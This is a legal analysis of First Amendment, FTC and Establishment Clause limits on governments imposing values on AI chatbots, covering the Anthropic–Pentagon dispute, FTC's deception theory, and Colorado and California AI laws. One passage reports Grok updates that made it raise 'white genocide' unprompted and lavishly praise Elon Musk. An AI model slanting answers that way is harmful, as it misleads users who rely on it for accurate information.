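The government's best argument is that refusing to sell on the buyer's terms is a bargaining position, and that a vendor should not be able to make it protected speech by announcing it. Otherwise any supplier that expected to lose a contract could publish an essay and then sue. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight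 to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The unpredictability of AI models strengthens the point. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin's answer was that this is true of every developer's models, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it.

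Anthropic's best argument is that the government did far more damage than it would have by ending its business with the company. The Pentagon could have removed Claude from its systems under ordinary purchasing rules, and Amodei had offered to help it leave. After the government acted, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Other developers could see what might happen to them if they also refused the Pentagon's demands. Henderson thought that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

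The distinction between a government choosing what to buy and punishing a vendor does not depend on sympathy for the vendor's politics, as Alan Rozenshtein's position shows. He thinks the executive order on "woke AI" is probably constitutional, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from him supporting Anthropic.

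The third possibility is that the limits are conduct. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) supports this view. Law schools had kept military recruiters off campus to protest the armed forces' policy on gay people, and the Supreme Court held that Congress could require the schools to give recruiters equal access. Someone who saw recruiters working off campus could not know that the school was protesting unless the school explained it, so the message came from the explanation. A contract term against autonomous weapons is similar because it restricts what a customer does, and nobody learns Anthropic's reasons for it unless the company gives them.

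A limit on what a model says about a political subject has a better claim to be speech, if courts accept that training choices can be speech at all, because users can read the result in the model's answers. For example, a developer might train its chatbot not to present systemic racism as established fact, or not to deny that it exists. A value requirement raises a harder question than Anthropic's case did, because the vendor would be refusing a term about expression.

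Suppose a vendor refuses version A of the hypothetical rule, which covers only the agency's own chatbot, and publicly calls the clause propaganda. The agency can reject the bid because the product does not meet its specification. If the vendor accepts the clause but still calls it propaganda, and the agency cancels the contract because of the remark, *Umbehr* protects the vendor. If the agency also warns the vendor's private customers to leave, *Vullo* also protects it.

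But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, officials could avoid these protections by calling a disputed term essential, waiting for the vendor to refuse it, and then saying that they acted because of the refusal. The vendor would have trouble showing retaliation, although it could still argue that the term was an unconstitutional condition. Officials would find it harder to use the 2018 act this way against the vendor of a chatbot that answers history questions, because they would have to explain how the chatbot's opinions endanger national security.

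### Pressure without a contract

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to four AI companies about their chatbots' low ranking of Trump on antisemitism. He asked for internal records about how they trained their models and suggested that they might be violating state consumer-protection law. Because he was not buying anything from the companies, he could not say, as a customer can, that he wanted a different product, and could rely only on his power to investigate and sue.

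The attorney general can argue that his letter is not a punishment and that he is supposed to investigate deception. But the letter gave little reason to suspect deception other than the ranking itself.

Courts have sometimes stopped officials at this early stage. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), on which *Vullo* relies, a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the distributors stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court treated the scheme as censorship. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had reported on advertising beside extremist posts on X. The court found that the demand was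 probably retaliation, even though Texas had not yet sued or fined the group.

The AI companies could use both cases against a letter like Bailey's, but they would have to show that the chatbot's ranking was their speech or that they were defending their users' right to read it. Media Matters did not have this difficulty because its own staff wrote the article. A company may also decide that suing is more trouble than training its chatbot to stop ranking presidents. Users would then lose that answer, and no court would rule on the letter.

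## May a government require accurate or balanced answers from every AI product?

An attorney general such as Bailey must rely on existing law, but a legislature can pass new laws. It might enact version C of the hypothetical rule, which would bar every provider from offering a model that presents systemic racism as established fact. Or it might pass a milder-sounding law that requires every chatbot to answer accurately or to give both sides of a political question. If courts accept that developers or users have a free-speech interest in a model's answers, they would judge such a law under one of several tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

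### The tests a court would apply

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. Courts are even harsher on viewpoint discrimination. Version C discriminates by viewpoint because it would still allow models to present the absence of systemic racism as established fact. Banning both claims would make the law more even-handed, but it would still restrict speech because of its message.

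A government might reply that a chatbot provides a service, like a doctor or an accountant, and that states routinely regulate services. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes this reply harder to defend. In that case, a Colorado counsellor challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) cites the decision as authority that the strict rules on viewpoint apply even when a licensed professional is talking to one client, and that a law's label does not settle whether it regulates speech.

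A law that required only accuracy would be hard to defend under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime. Four justices applied the strictest test and found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. Two others used a looser test and reached the same result. Even the three dissenters warned against punishing supposedly false statements about history or the social sciences, which both cover systemic racism, because officials might suppress true ones.

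*Alvarez* left in place laws against particular harmful falsehoods, such as fraud, defamation and perjury. A narrow law against wrong medicine doses in AI answers could similarly rest on a checkable fact and an identifiable injury, so courts could uphold it without letting officials correct a model's opinions on immigration.

Governments have more power over advertising. They can prohibit false or misleading claims about a product and can sometimes make a seller add information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention the costs. A state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception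 and not unduly burdensome.

The Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The majority refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not describe the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require a chatbot to carry a label saying that its answers may contain errors, but probably not one saying that systemic racism is a disputed theory.

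### Enforced balance on the air and in print

The United States once required the whole broadcasting industry to be balanced. From 1949, the fairness doctrine of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a fair hearing. A related rule entitled people to reply if a station attacked their character during such coverage.

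*Red Lion* began in 1964, when a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack by a conservative preacher, Billy James Hargis, on Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The Supreme Court upheld both the order and the fairness doctrine in 1969 without a dissent. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose who got a licence. The Court thought the government could also require licence holders to give others airtime.

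Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously reached the opposite result for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, wanted the *Herald* to print his replies to two hostile editorials, as a state law required. Florida argued that a few owners had come to dominate the press and that ordinary people could no longer answer them. The Court took this complaint seriously but held that the state could not tell editors what to print. It added that editors who feared having to print replies might avoid controversy.

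The FCC later concluded, similarly, that the fairness doctrine discouraged broadcasters from covering disputed issues, and it stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987. Several European countries still require impartiality from broadcasters.

A chatbot does not use a scarce public frequency, so in the respect that mattered most in *Red Lion*, it is more like a newspaper than a radio station. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court declined to apply the scarcity argument to the internet. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but Florida unsuccessfully made a similar argument about newspapers.

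Search engines may be a closer comparison than either. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, relies on *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which a federal court in New York held that the Chinese search engine Baidu had a right to exercise editorial judgment over its results. The plaintiffs had accused Baidu of hiding pro-democracy material, so the decision protected a company accused of censoring on behalf of the Chinese government. ICLE thinks chatbots deserve at least as much protection. However, a chatbot often gives a single answer rather than a page of competing links, which makes a duty of balance more attractive. Still, unlike a radio listener in 1964, a chatbot user can ask for the opposing case.

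A fairness doctrine for chatbots would also be harder to apply. The FCC looked at a station's coverage as a whole, so a station could balance one programme with another. A chatbot has no schedule, and each user sees only their own conversation, so a regulator would have to demand balance in every answer or test the model on a sample of questions. Either way, a company might find it cheapest to train the model to decline political questions, much as broadcasters and editors might avoid controversy. Users would then get fewer views than before.

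### The FTC's theory of deception

In its proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, the FTC tries to address political slant through its power over deceptive business practices, rather than by ordering balance directly. The statement responds to Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump directed the agency on 11 December 2025 to explain how the law on deception applies to AI models (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The FTC voted 2–0 to ask for public comment. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency is not publicly known to have adopted a final version.

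Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, agrees with parts of the proposal and takes others apart. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices, applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses.
2. AI companies "have represented explicitly and implicitly" that their models aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
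3. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on it. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them over 90% of the time.
4. A company that steers its model towards an undisclosed ideological objective therefore misleads its customers, whatever its motive.
5. The deception is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers choose or do.
6. The company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what customers expect.

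The FTC generally excludes hallucinations from its theory, meaning false statements that models generate because of technical limits. It also exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, and restrictions that a developer imposes for cybersecurity. An accidental political lean would seem to fall outside the theory too, because nobody steered the model towards it.

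Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The FTC has taken action against DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. In both cases the agency could compare a specific claim with what the product did.

The second premise is much weaker. The FTC's examples include slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", and Sayyed notes that the agency normally treats such phrases as puffery, exaggeration that sensible customers do not take literally. When a claim is only implied and its meaning is unclear, the FTC's 1983 policy calls for outside evidence of how customers understand it, such as surveys, but the agency offers none. It also attributes one promise to the whole industry, although the companies advertise different things. xAI calls its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes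 Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

ICLE adds that companies warn users about errors. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all state in their terms that outputs may be inaccurate. The FTC has a fair answer, which is that someone who reads that a model makes mistakes would not expect the company to have slanted it on purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service also does little to correct a prominent advertisement, as Sayyed accepts.

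The figure about unchecked answers shows that people rely on chatbots, but it does not establish the third premise, because they might do so while expecting a model to balance accuracy against safety, tact and the law. The FTC concedes that models are likely to pursue several objectives at once and that customers will often expect this. It therefore has to explain which undisclosed objectives are deceptive, and it admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

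The evidence that companies are secretly distorting facts is also thin. According to Sayyed, the FTC relies mainly on one Fox News story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He thinks customers might well care about a hidden agenda, so the FTC may be able to prove materiality in a particular case. But he thinks it should not presume materiality for an entire industry.

A more basic objection is that no neutral model exists for a company to distort. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build AI systems. The *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a filing by three advocacy groups, explain that a model is unsuitable for many useful tasks after only its first stage of training. A developer has to decide in post-training what counts as a good answer. The groups are right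 that nobody can recover an "unaltered" model by removing these decisions, but a company can still mislead people about the decisions it made.

### Can the FTC check the promise without judging the answers?

The free-speech objection would remain even if the FTC proved every premise. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that a chatbot's answers are mostly non-commercial speech, which the agency has never policed for objectivity. Their best example is a 2004 petition to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he could not assess the slogan "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 made an even bolder claim, that it was free of political, religious and social bias, but the FTC's cases against encyclopedia publishers have concerned their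 sales practices.

The joint filing applies the FTC's theory to newspapers. Under that theory, an agency could reason that newspapers claim to report the truth, that readers believe them, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must therefore change its coverage or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people would regard this as ordinary consumer protection. Objections also come from outside the left. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that state AI laws threaten to become an expensive patchwork, but opposes "algorithmic speech-policing" by federal officials. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also shares the FTC's concern about state laws but urges it to use its own authority sparingly.

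The best reply is to narrow the theory to promises about how a company trains its model. Suppose a developer advertises that it does not train its chatbot to favour either party, but its records show that it fine-tuned the chatbot on answers typical of one party's voters. Liu and colleagues showed how easily a developer could do such fine-tuning. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the records without deciding whether any answer about immigration was correct. Muris could not make a similar comparison for "Fair and Balanced", because that phrase is an opinion about journalism.

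Sayyed similarly recommends limiting enforcement to facts the agency can verify, such as whether a model followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources the company named. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". That seems right when a company vaguely promises objectivity, but wrong when it makes a specific promise about training. Even the three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

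Under the narrow theory, a company could comply by withdrawing its promise of neutrality. That might not be enough under the FTC's broader theory, because the agency also infers a promise from the general purpose of AI models. A developer that never mentioned neutrality could still have to change its model or publish a disclaimer.

The FTC's choice of examples makes the constitutional problem worse. It warns about "equity", attempts to correct "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", but gives no comparable example from the right. Its theory seems to fit Grok at least as well. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that one update led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and that another led it to extravagantly praise Elon Musk, who controls xAI. They say that the FTC never investigated,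 although xAI sells Grok as truth-seeking. A company facing enforcement over left-wing slant could cite this history to argue that officials object to its viewpoint rather than to deception.

### Rules that require disclosure

The FTC can answer that its theory bans no opinion, since a company may keep any slant it discloses. But the agency wants disclaimers to be more "persistent and prominent" the further a model departs from what users expect, and it does not specify the wording. If a developer had to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, it would be adopting the government's criticism of its work. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the SEC make companies say that their products had not been found "conflict free", a phrase about minerals from war zones in and around the Congo. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid this problem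 by expressly accepting a factual description in the company's own words.

The three groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. A prompt already exists, so the developer would not have to write anything new or take a position on whether it is biased. Executive Order 14319 lets vendors offer their prompts as evidence of compliance when they sell to agencies, and the groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about prompts. Such a law would probably have a better chance in court than the FTC's disclaimers. But it would miss a good deal of political bias, because a developer can introduce bias in post-training that does not show in the prompt.

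California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. The case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in November 2026.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The ACLU cites the case for the principle that a state may not make a platform give its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". A list of data sources does not express a view in that sense. If California demanded an assessment of how biased the data was, it would be requiring a view, because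 two honest developers could disagree about the same data.

xAI can still argue that *Zauderer* concerned a misleading advertisement and that California has not shown that anyone was misled. Courts disagree about how far the *Zauderer* test extends beyond preventing deception. The trade-secret claim is separate, and xAI could win on it without establishing any right to control a model's values. The California law does not tell a model what to say about anything, so it is not a value requirement, though a developer that has to publish its sources may choose them more cautiously.

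Whether a government may require a button for reporting harmful answers can depend on small details. According to the ACLU, the federal appeals court in New York thought a similar requirement for social networks would compel speech if it made them provide a dedicated button for "hateful conduct" as the state defined it.

### Washington's case against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365 is mainly about state AI laws. Under it, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge those laws, and the FTC was to explain when federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes the position that federal law preempts state laws that require companies to deceive their customers, and gives Colorado's "recently revised Artificial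 Intelligence Act" as the example.

This argument conflicts with the rest of the proposal. The agency accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, a developer can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, tell its customers, and comply with both governments. Sayyed makes this point and adds that the extra burden of disclosure does not put the laws in conflict. ICLE, which favours uniform national rules, says it knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also obeying the FTC Act. It suggests that the agency may have meant only that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception, which is a true but much weaker claim.

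A policy statement also lacks the force of law. The three groups compare the proposal with the FCC's attempt to enforce a policy statement on internet freedom against Comcast. The D.C. Circuit threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any power Congress had given it. A separate section of the December order calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which suggests that its drafters understood this limit. In the meantime, a state law remains in force unless a court blocks it or the state changes it.

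### Is a duty not to discriminate a value requirement?

In 2024, Colorado passed the law that the White House most disliked, Senate Bill 24-205. It covered "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about jobs, education, loans, health care and housing. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included both deliberate unequal treatment and unjustified differences in outcome between groups. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), it was the first comprehensive US statute on the subject. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and it never took effect in its original form.

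xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that an AI model is protected expression. The federal government asked to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a case against state AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. It relied on a different part of the Constitution. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between races and sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

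Weiser agreed in court not to enforce the law while the legislature considered replacing it, according to the Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional news site. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the original rules had been repealed by July. The repeal removed the duty at the centre of xAI's suit, so courts may never decide whether that duty was constitutional.

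The question of principle still matters because other states could copy the 2024 law. A law about who gets a job does not seem to concern the judgments a model expresses. The ACLU argues that discrimination is conduct. It relies on *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from listing job advertisements under separate headings for men and women. The headings were words, but they helped employers discriminate illegally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the Court gave a similar example of an employer who has to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

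This is persuasive for a program that scores job applicants. An applicant with a low score loses the chance of a job, and nobody is trying to tell them anything about race or sex. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a man had applied without success for more than a hundred jobs that used the same screening tool, and a federal judge let him sue its maker under existing discrimination law. His suit challenged those rejections rather than any opinion expressed through the tool.

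The FTC replies that a developer may have to make the tool less accurate to equalise its results. This could be true when a test predicts job performance well and one group scores lower on average, because ignoring the test would make the predictions worse. But the ACLU describes a LinkedIn system that recommended men more often because they searched for jobs more aggressively, which had little to do with their qualifications. Correcting that system would have made it fairer and more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, likewise rejects the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. The FTC would have to show that a law requires false results in a particular kind of decision, and it has not shown this for Colorado's law.

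Colorado's 2024 law did take a position on a disputed value by treating some unequal results of neutral rules as discrimination. People disagree about whether such results are unfair. But federal employment law has also treated some of them as discrimination since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements kept black workers out of better jobs and had no proven connection to the work. Almost every law about conduct, including the minimum wage, rests on some moral view, so resting on one is not enough to make a law a value requirement.

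xAI's argument is stronger when the same model also chats with the public. To stop a model from favouring male applicants, a developer might retrain it in a way that also changes its answers to questions about men and women. Courts usually accept such side effects when a law aims at conduct, and a developer may be able to confine the change to a separate hiring product. The 2024 law also had a provision that reached closer to speech. Chatbots that answered questions could qualify for an exemption from the high-risk category if their use policy barred "discriminatory or harmful" content. "Harmful" could easily include an opinion, and a state that made an exemption depend on removing such opinions would need a better justification than the ban on discriminatory hiring.

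The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is narrower. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation explain that it covers technology that materially influences important decisions and excludes systems not intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use their systems must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new act helps divide responsibility. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise arranged, so a landlord who asks a general chatbot to rank tenants might be liable for the result even if the chatbot's developer is not. The act does not apply when a student asks the same chatbot whether landlords discriminate.

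## Does the ban on establishing religion reach official values that are not religious?

Free-speech law probably allows version A of the hypothetical rule, because an agency can choose the viewpoint of its own message. But the Establishment Clause also limits the government's own speech, as the Supreme Court noted in *Summum*, the park-monument case. If courts read "religion" broadly enough, critics of version A would have the constitutional argument they otherwise lack.

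### What the clause forbids

For decades courts applied a test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). A law needed a secular purpose, its main effect could neither advance nor inhibit religion, and it could not excessively entangle the government with religion. Judges also applied an endorsement test, asking whether a reasonable observer would think the government was endorsing a religion. A school chatbot that taught scripture as truth would have failed both tests.

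The Supreme Court rejected these tests in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), siding with a public-school football coach who had prayed on the field after games. Courts now interpret the clause by reference to "historical practices and understandings". They still consider coercion, so a school cannot make its pupils pray. But the Court left open how much pressure counts as coercion, and what happens to older decisions that relied on *Lemon*.

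The government also may not prefer one denomination to another. In *Larson v. Valente* (1982), Minnesota excused religious charities from its reporting rules only if they raised more than half their money from their own members. The Court struck down this condition, which burdened newer groups such as the Unification Church. In *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin* (2025), the state had denied a Catholic charity an exemption from unemployment tax because it served people of all faiths and did not try to convert them. The Court ruled unanimously for the charity.

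An AI law could easily break this rule. Suppose version C exempted religious chatbots, such as the Catholic product Truthly, but only if they served mainly members of their own faith. That condition would resemble Minnesota's, and a court would apply strict scrutiny to the exemption even though the law was about race.

### A school chatbot that answers from scripture

In June 2025 Texas ordered its public schools to display the Ten Commandments in every classroom. The Supreme Court had struck down a similar Kentucky law in *Stone v. Graham* (1980) because it had no secular purpose. But in April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the Texas law by nine votes to eight in *Nathan v. Alamo Heights Independent School District*. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan reasoned that *Stone* rested entirely on *Lemon* and so stopped being good law when *Lemon* did.

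Duncan then compared the law with the religious establishments that Americans knew in the eighteenth century, above all the Church of England. These typically involved government control of doctrine and clergy, compulsory attendance, religious taxes, bans on dissenting worship, the use of churches for civil functions, and limits on dissenters' political rights. The poster had none of these features. In his account, coercion meant pressure to take part in worship, and a poster is not "a summons to prayer".

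Suppose Texas went further and required the chatbot in its schools to answer pupils' moral questions from the Ten Commandments. A Hindu girl asks whether her family is wrong to pray before a statue at home, and the chatbot replies that God forbids graven images. Duncan's opinion does not clearly allow this. He stressed that nobody taught pupils to adopt the commandments and that Texas had not told teachers to "proselytize students who ask about the displays". The chatbot would be doing roughly what those teachers were not told to do.

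Duncan's definition of coercion still gives Texas an argument, because the girl does not have to pray, recite anything or agree. He wrote that a state would create something like an establishment if it made children recite scripted prayers or join in worship. A chatbot that led the class in prayer would therefore violate the clause. But if only pressure to worship counts as coercion, a chatbot could teach a lot of doctrine without violating it.

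The dissenting judges would find the example easier to decide. Religion Clause's *5th Circuit En Banc Upholds Texas Law Requiring Posting of 10 Commandments* (2026) reports that Judge Irma Ramirez and six colleagues thought *Stone* still bound the court. They also thought the law was invalid even under *Kennedy*, because pupils who must attend school and see scripture all day will feel "subtle coercive pressure". A chatbot that corrects a child's beliefs puts more pressure on her than a poster does.

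A chatbot also has to interpret the commandments. If a pupil asks whether "Thou shalt not kill" covers executions, it has to answer a question on which churches disagree. The Texas families argued that the state had already picked a Protestant version of the commandments. Duncan replied that the rule in *Larson* applies when the government distributes burdens and benefits, and does not apply to the government's own religious language. Otherwise, he suggested, cities with names like Corpus Christi would be discriminating. He also thought judges were not competent to decide which tradition the text favoured. These answers work less well for a chatbot that tells a Catholic pupil that her church misreads the commandment on images. A judge could see, without deciding who was right, that the state had taken a side in that dispute.

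Anyone challenging a rule that tells a chatbot to draw on scripture might have to wait until it has given actual answers. The Fifth Circuit dismissed a case against Louisiana's similar law as premature, because local boards could decide what the displays looked like and whether to surround them with other documents. Judges could assess Texas's law in advance because it fixed the exact words. The chatbot rule is more like Louisiana's law, since it leaves the wording to the model. Parents could use saved conversations as evidence of what the chatbot said.

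The ruling may not last. Chapman (2026), in *Nathan v. Alamo Heights Independent School District*, writes that the court chose a path that leads to "religious conformity". His criticism carries some weight because he co-wrote a book that Duncan cites repeatedly for the history. Associated Press' *Supreme Court asked to review Texas law requiring the Ten Commandments* (2026) reports that the families asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. The ACLU's *Joint Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues on their behalf that only the Supreme Court can overrule *Stone*, which *Kennedy* never mentions. Payne (2026), in *Notre Dame scholars urge SCOTUS to reject Texas Ten Commandments law*, reports that scholars at Notre Dame, a Catholic university, also made a filing against the law.

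Schneider (2026), in *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year to decide*, expects the justices to announce in 2027 whether they will hear the case. He reports that Texas's incoming attorney general would not defend the law. Walsh (2026), in *Ten Commandments in Classrooms*, reports that five states now have laws requiring or authorising classroom displays of the Ten Commandments.

The outcome could also affect rules that require balance. Louisiana required schools that taught evolution to teach "creation science" as well, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) for lack of a secular purpose. Duncan lists *Edwards* among the cases that used the *Lemon* test. If *Stone* is no longer good law because *Lemon* is not, a state could argue the same about *Edwards* and then require its school chatbot to present both accounts of how species arose.

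Adults who use an agency's website are under less pressure than schoolchildren. Courts would almost certainly allow a tax chatbot to end its answers with "In God We Trust", since the same words appear on the currency. A chatbot that told users there is no God would be a harder case. In *Abington v. Schempp* (1963), the Supreme Court said that a state may not establish a "religion of secularism" by showing hostility to religion. But an official denial of God involves no worship, tithes or clergy, so Duncan's test, taken literally, might permit it as readily as the poster. This is a reason to doubt that the test covers everything the clause forbids.

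### Secular lessons and religious objections

The First Amendment also protects the free exercise of religion, and this protection can limit official values that have no religious content. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), a Maryland school district had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary lessons and given teachers suggested replies to pupils. If a child expressed a view linking sex to biology, the suggested reply was "That comment is hurtful." The Supreme Court held that the district had burdened the religious rights of parents who could not withdraw their children from the lessons.

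A system prompt that tells a school chatbot how to answer questions about gender closely resembles those suggested replies. Religious parents could probably use *Mahmoud* against it, and so could the parents of the Hindu girl in Texas. But the families in *Mahmoud* won only the right to opt out. The Fifth Circuit emphasised that the Court had declined to "micromanage the public school curriculum" by ending the lessons for everyone. So a school could keep the chatbot and its instructions as long as it excused the children whose parents objected.

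*Mahmoud* also offers little help to someone whose objection is political. Parents with a view on whether a chatbot should present systemic racism as established fact would have to connect that view to their faith, and most could not honestly do so.

### Can a secular doctrine count as a religion?

Christian parents and teachers in Alabama tried to solve this problem in the 1980s by arguing that their schools were already teaching a religion, secular humanism. In March 1987 a federal judge, Brevard Hand, agreed and banned 44 textbooks. Some home economics books told pupils to work out their own values, which he took to be a humanist doctrine. Some history books said little about the role of religion in American life.

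The federal appeals court reversed the trial judge a few months later in *Smith v. Board of School Commissioners of Mobile County* (1987). Without deciding whether secular humanism is a religion, the court held that the books did not promote it. They encouraged independent thought, tolerance and self-respect, and the court reasoned that a lesson does not become religious because some religion agrees with it. The Supreme Court had made the same point in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), where it said that a state may outlaw theft even though Judaism and Christianity also condemn it. The appeals court also held that leaving facts about religion out of the history books did not amount to hostility towards religion.

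Under *Smith*, most attempts to call an AI value requirement an establishment of religion would fail. Version A and its reverse each match what some people believe about race, but neither requires the chatbot to promote a faith. The court in *Smith* applied the *Lemon* test, so its reasoning is partly out of date. The newer test helps such challengers even less, because it looks to historical establishments such as the Church of England, and a sentence about mortgage lending does not resemble one.

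Three other Supreme Court cases seem at first to point the other way:

- *Torcaso v. Watkins* (1961). Maryland refused to let Roy Torcaso become a notary because he would not declare a belief in God. The Court ruled for him, and a footnote listed "Secular Humanism" among religions that do not teach such a belief.
- *United States v. Seeger* (1965). The law excused men from military combat if their religion forbade it. The Court held that a sincere belief qualified if it occupied the same place in a man's life as God does for an orthodox believer.
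- *Welsh v. United States* (1970). Elliott Welsh had crossed out the reference to religious training on his application. He won anyway, because four justices thought that strong moral convictions could qualify and a fifth agreed with the result on other grounds.

These cases show that the government cannot always reserve rights and exemptions for people who believe in God, but not that every conviction a nonbeliever holds is religious. The footnote in *Torcaso* cited a dispute over a tax exemption for a humanist group that held weekly meetings, much as a church does. *Seeger* and *Welsh* interpreted a statute on the military draft, and the Constitution may use "religion" more narrowly. If it used the word as broadly as *Welsh* did, a public school that taught children to oppose war might be establishing a religion.

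Judges could avoid that result by defining religion broadly when they protect individuals and narrowly when they limit the government. But Justice Wiley Rutledge pointed out in *Everson v. Board of Education* (1947) that the word "religion" appears only once in the amendment and governs both clauses.

A doctrine can count as religious even if its promoters say it is not. In *Malnak v. Yogi* (1979), a federal appeals court stopped New Jersey high schools from teaching Transcendental Meditation, which the course's promoters presented as a science. Pupils had attended a ceremony where a teacher chanted and made offerings before a picture of a dead guru. In a separate opinion that other courts have since used, Judge Arlin Adams looked for three things: answers to ultimate questions such as the meaning of life and death, a comprehensive system of belief, and outward signs such as ceremonies and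 clergy. A rule about systemic racism has none of these. A government would come closer to meeting this test if it gave its chatbots a complete official philosophy of life, but even that philosophy would lack ceremonies and clergy.

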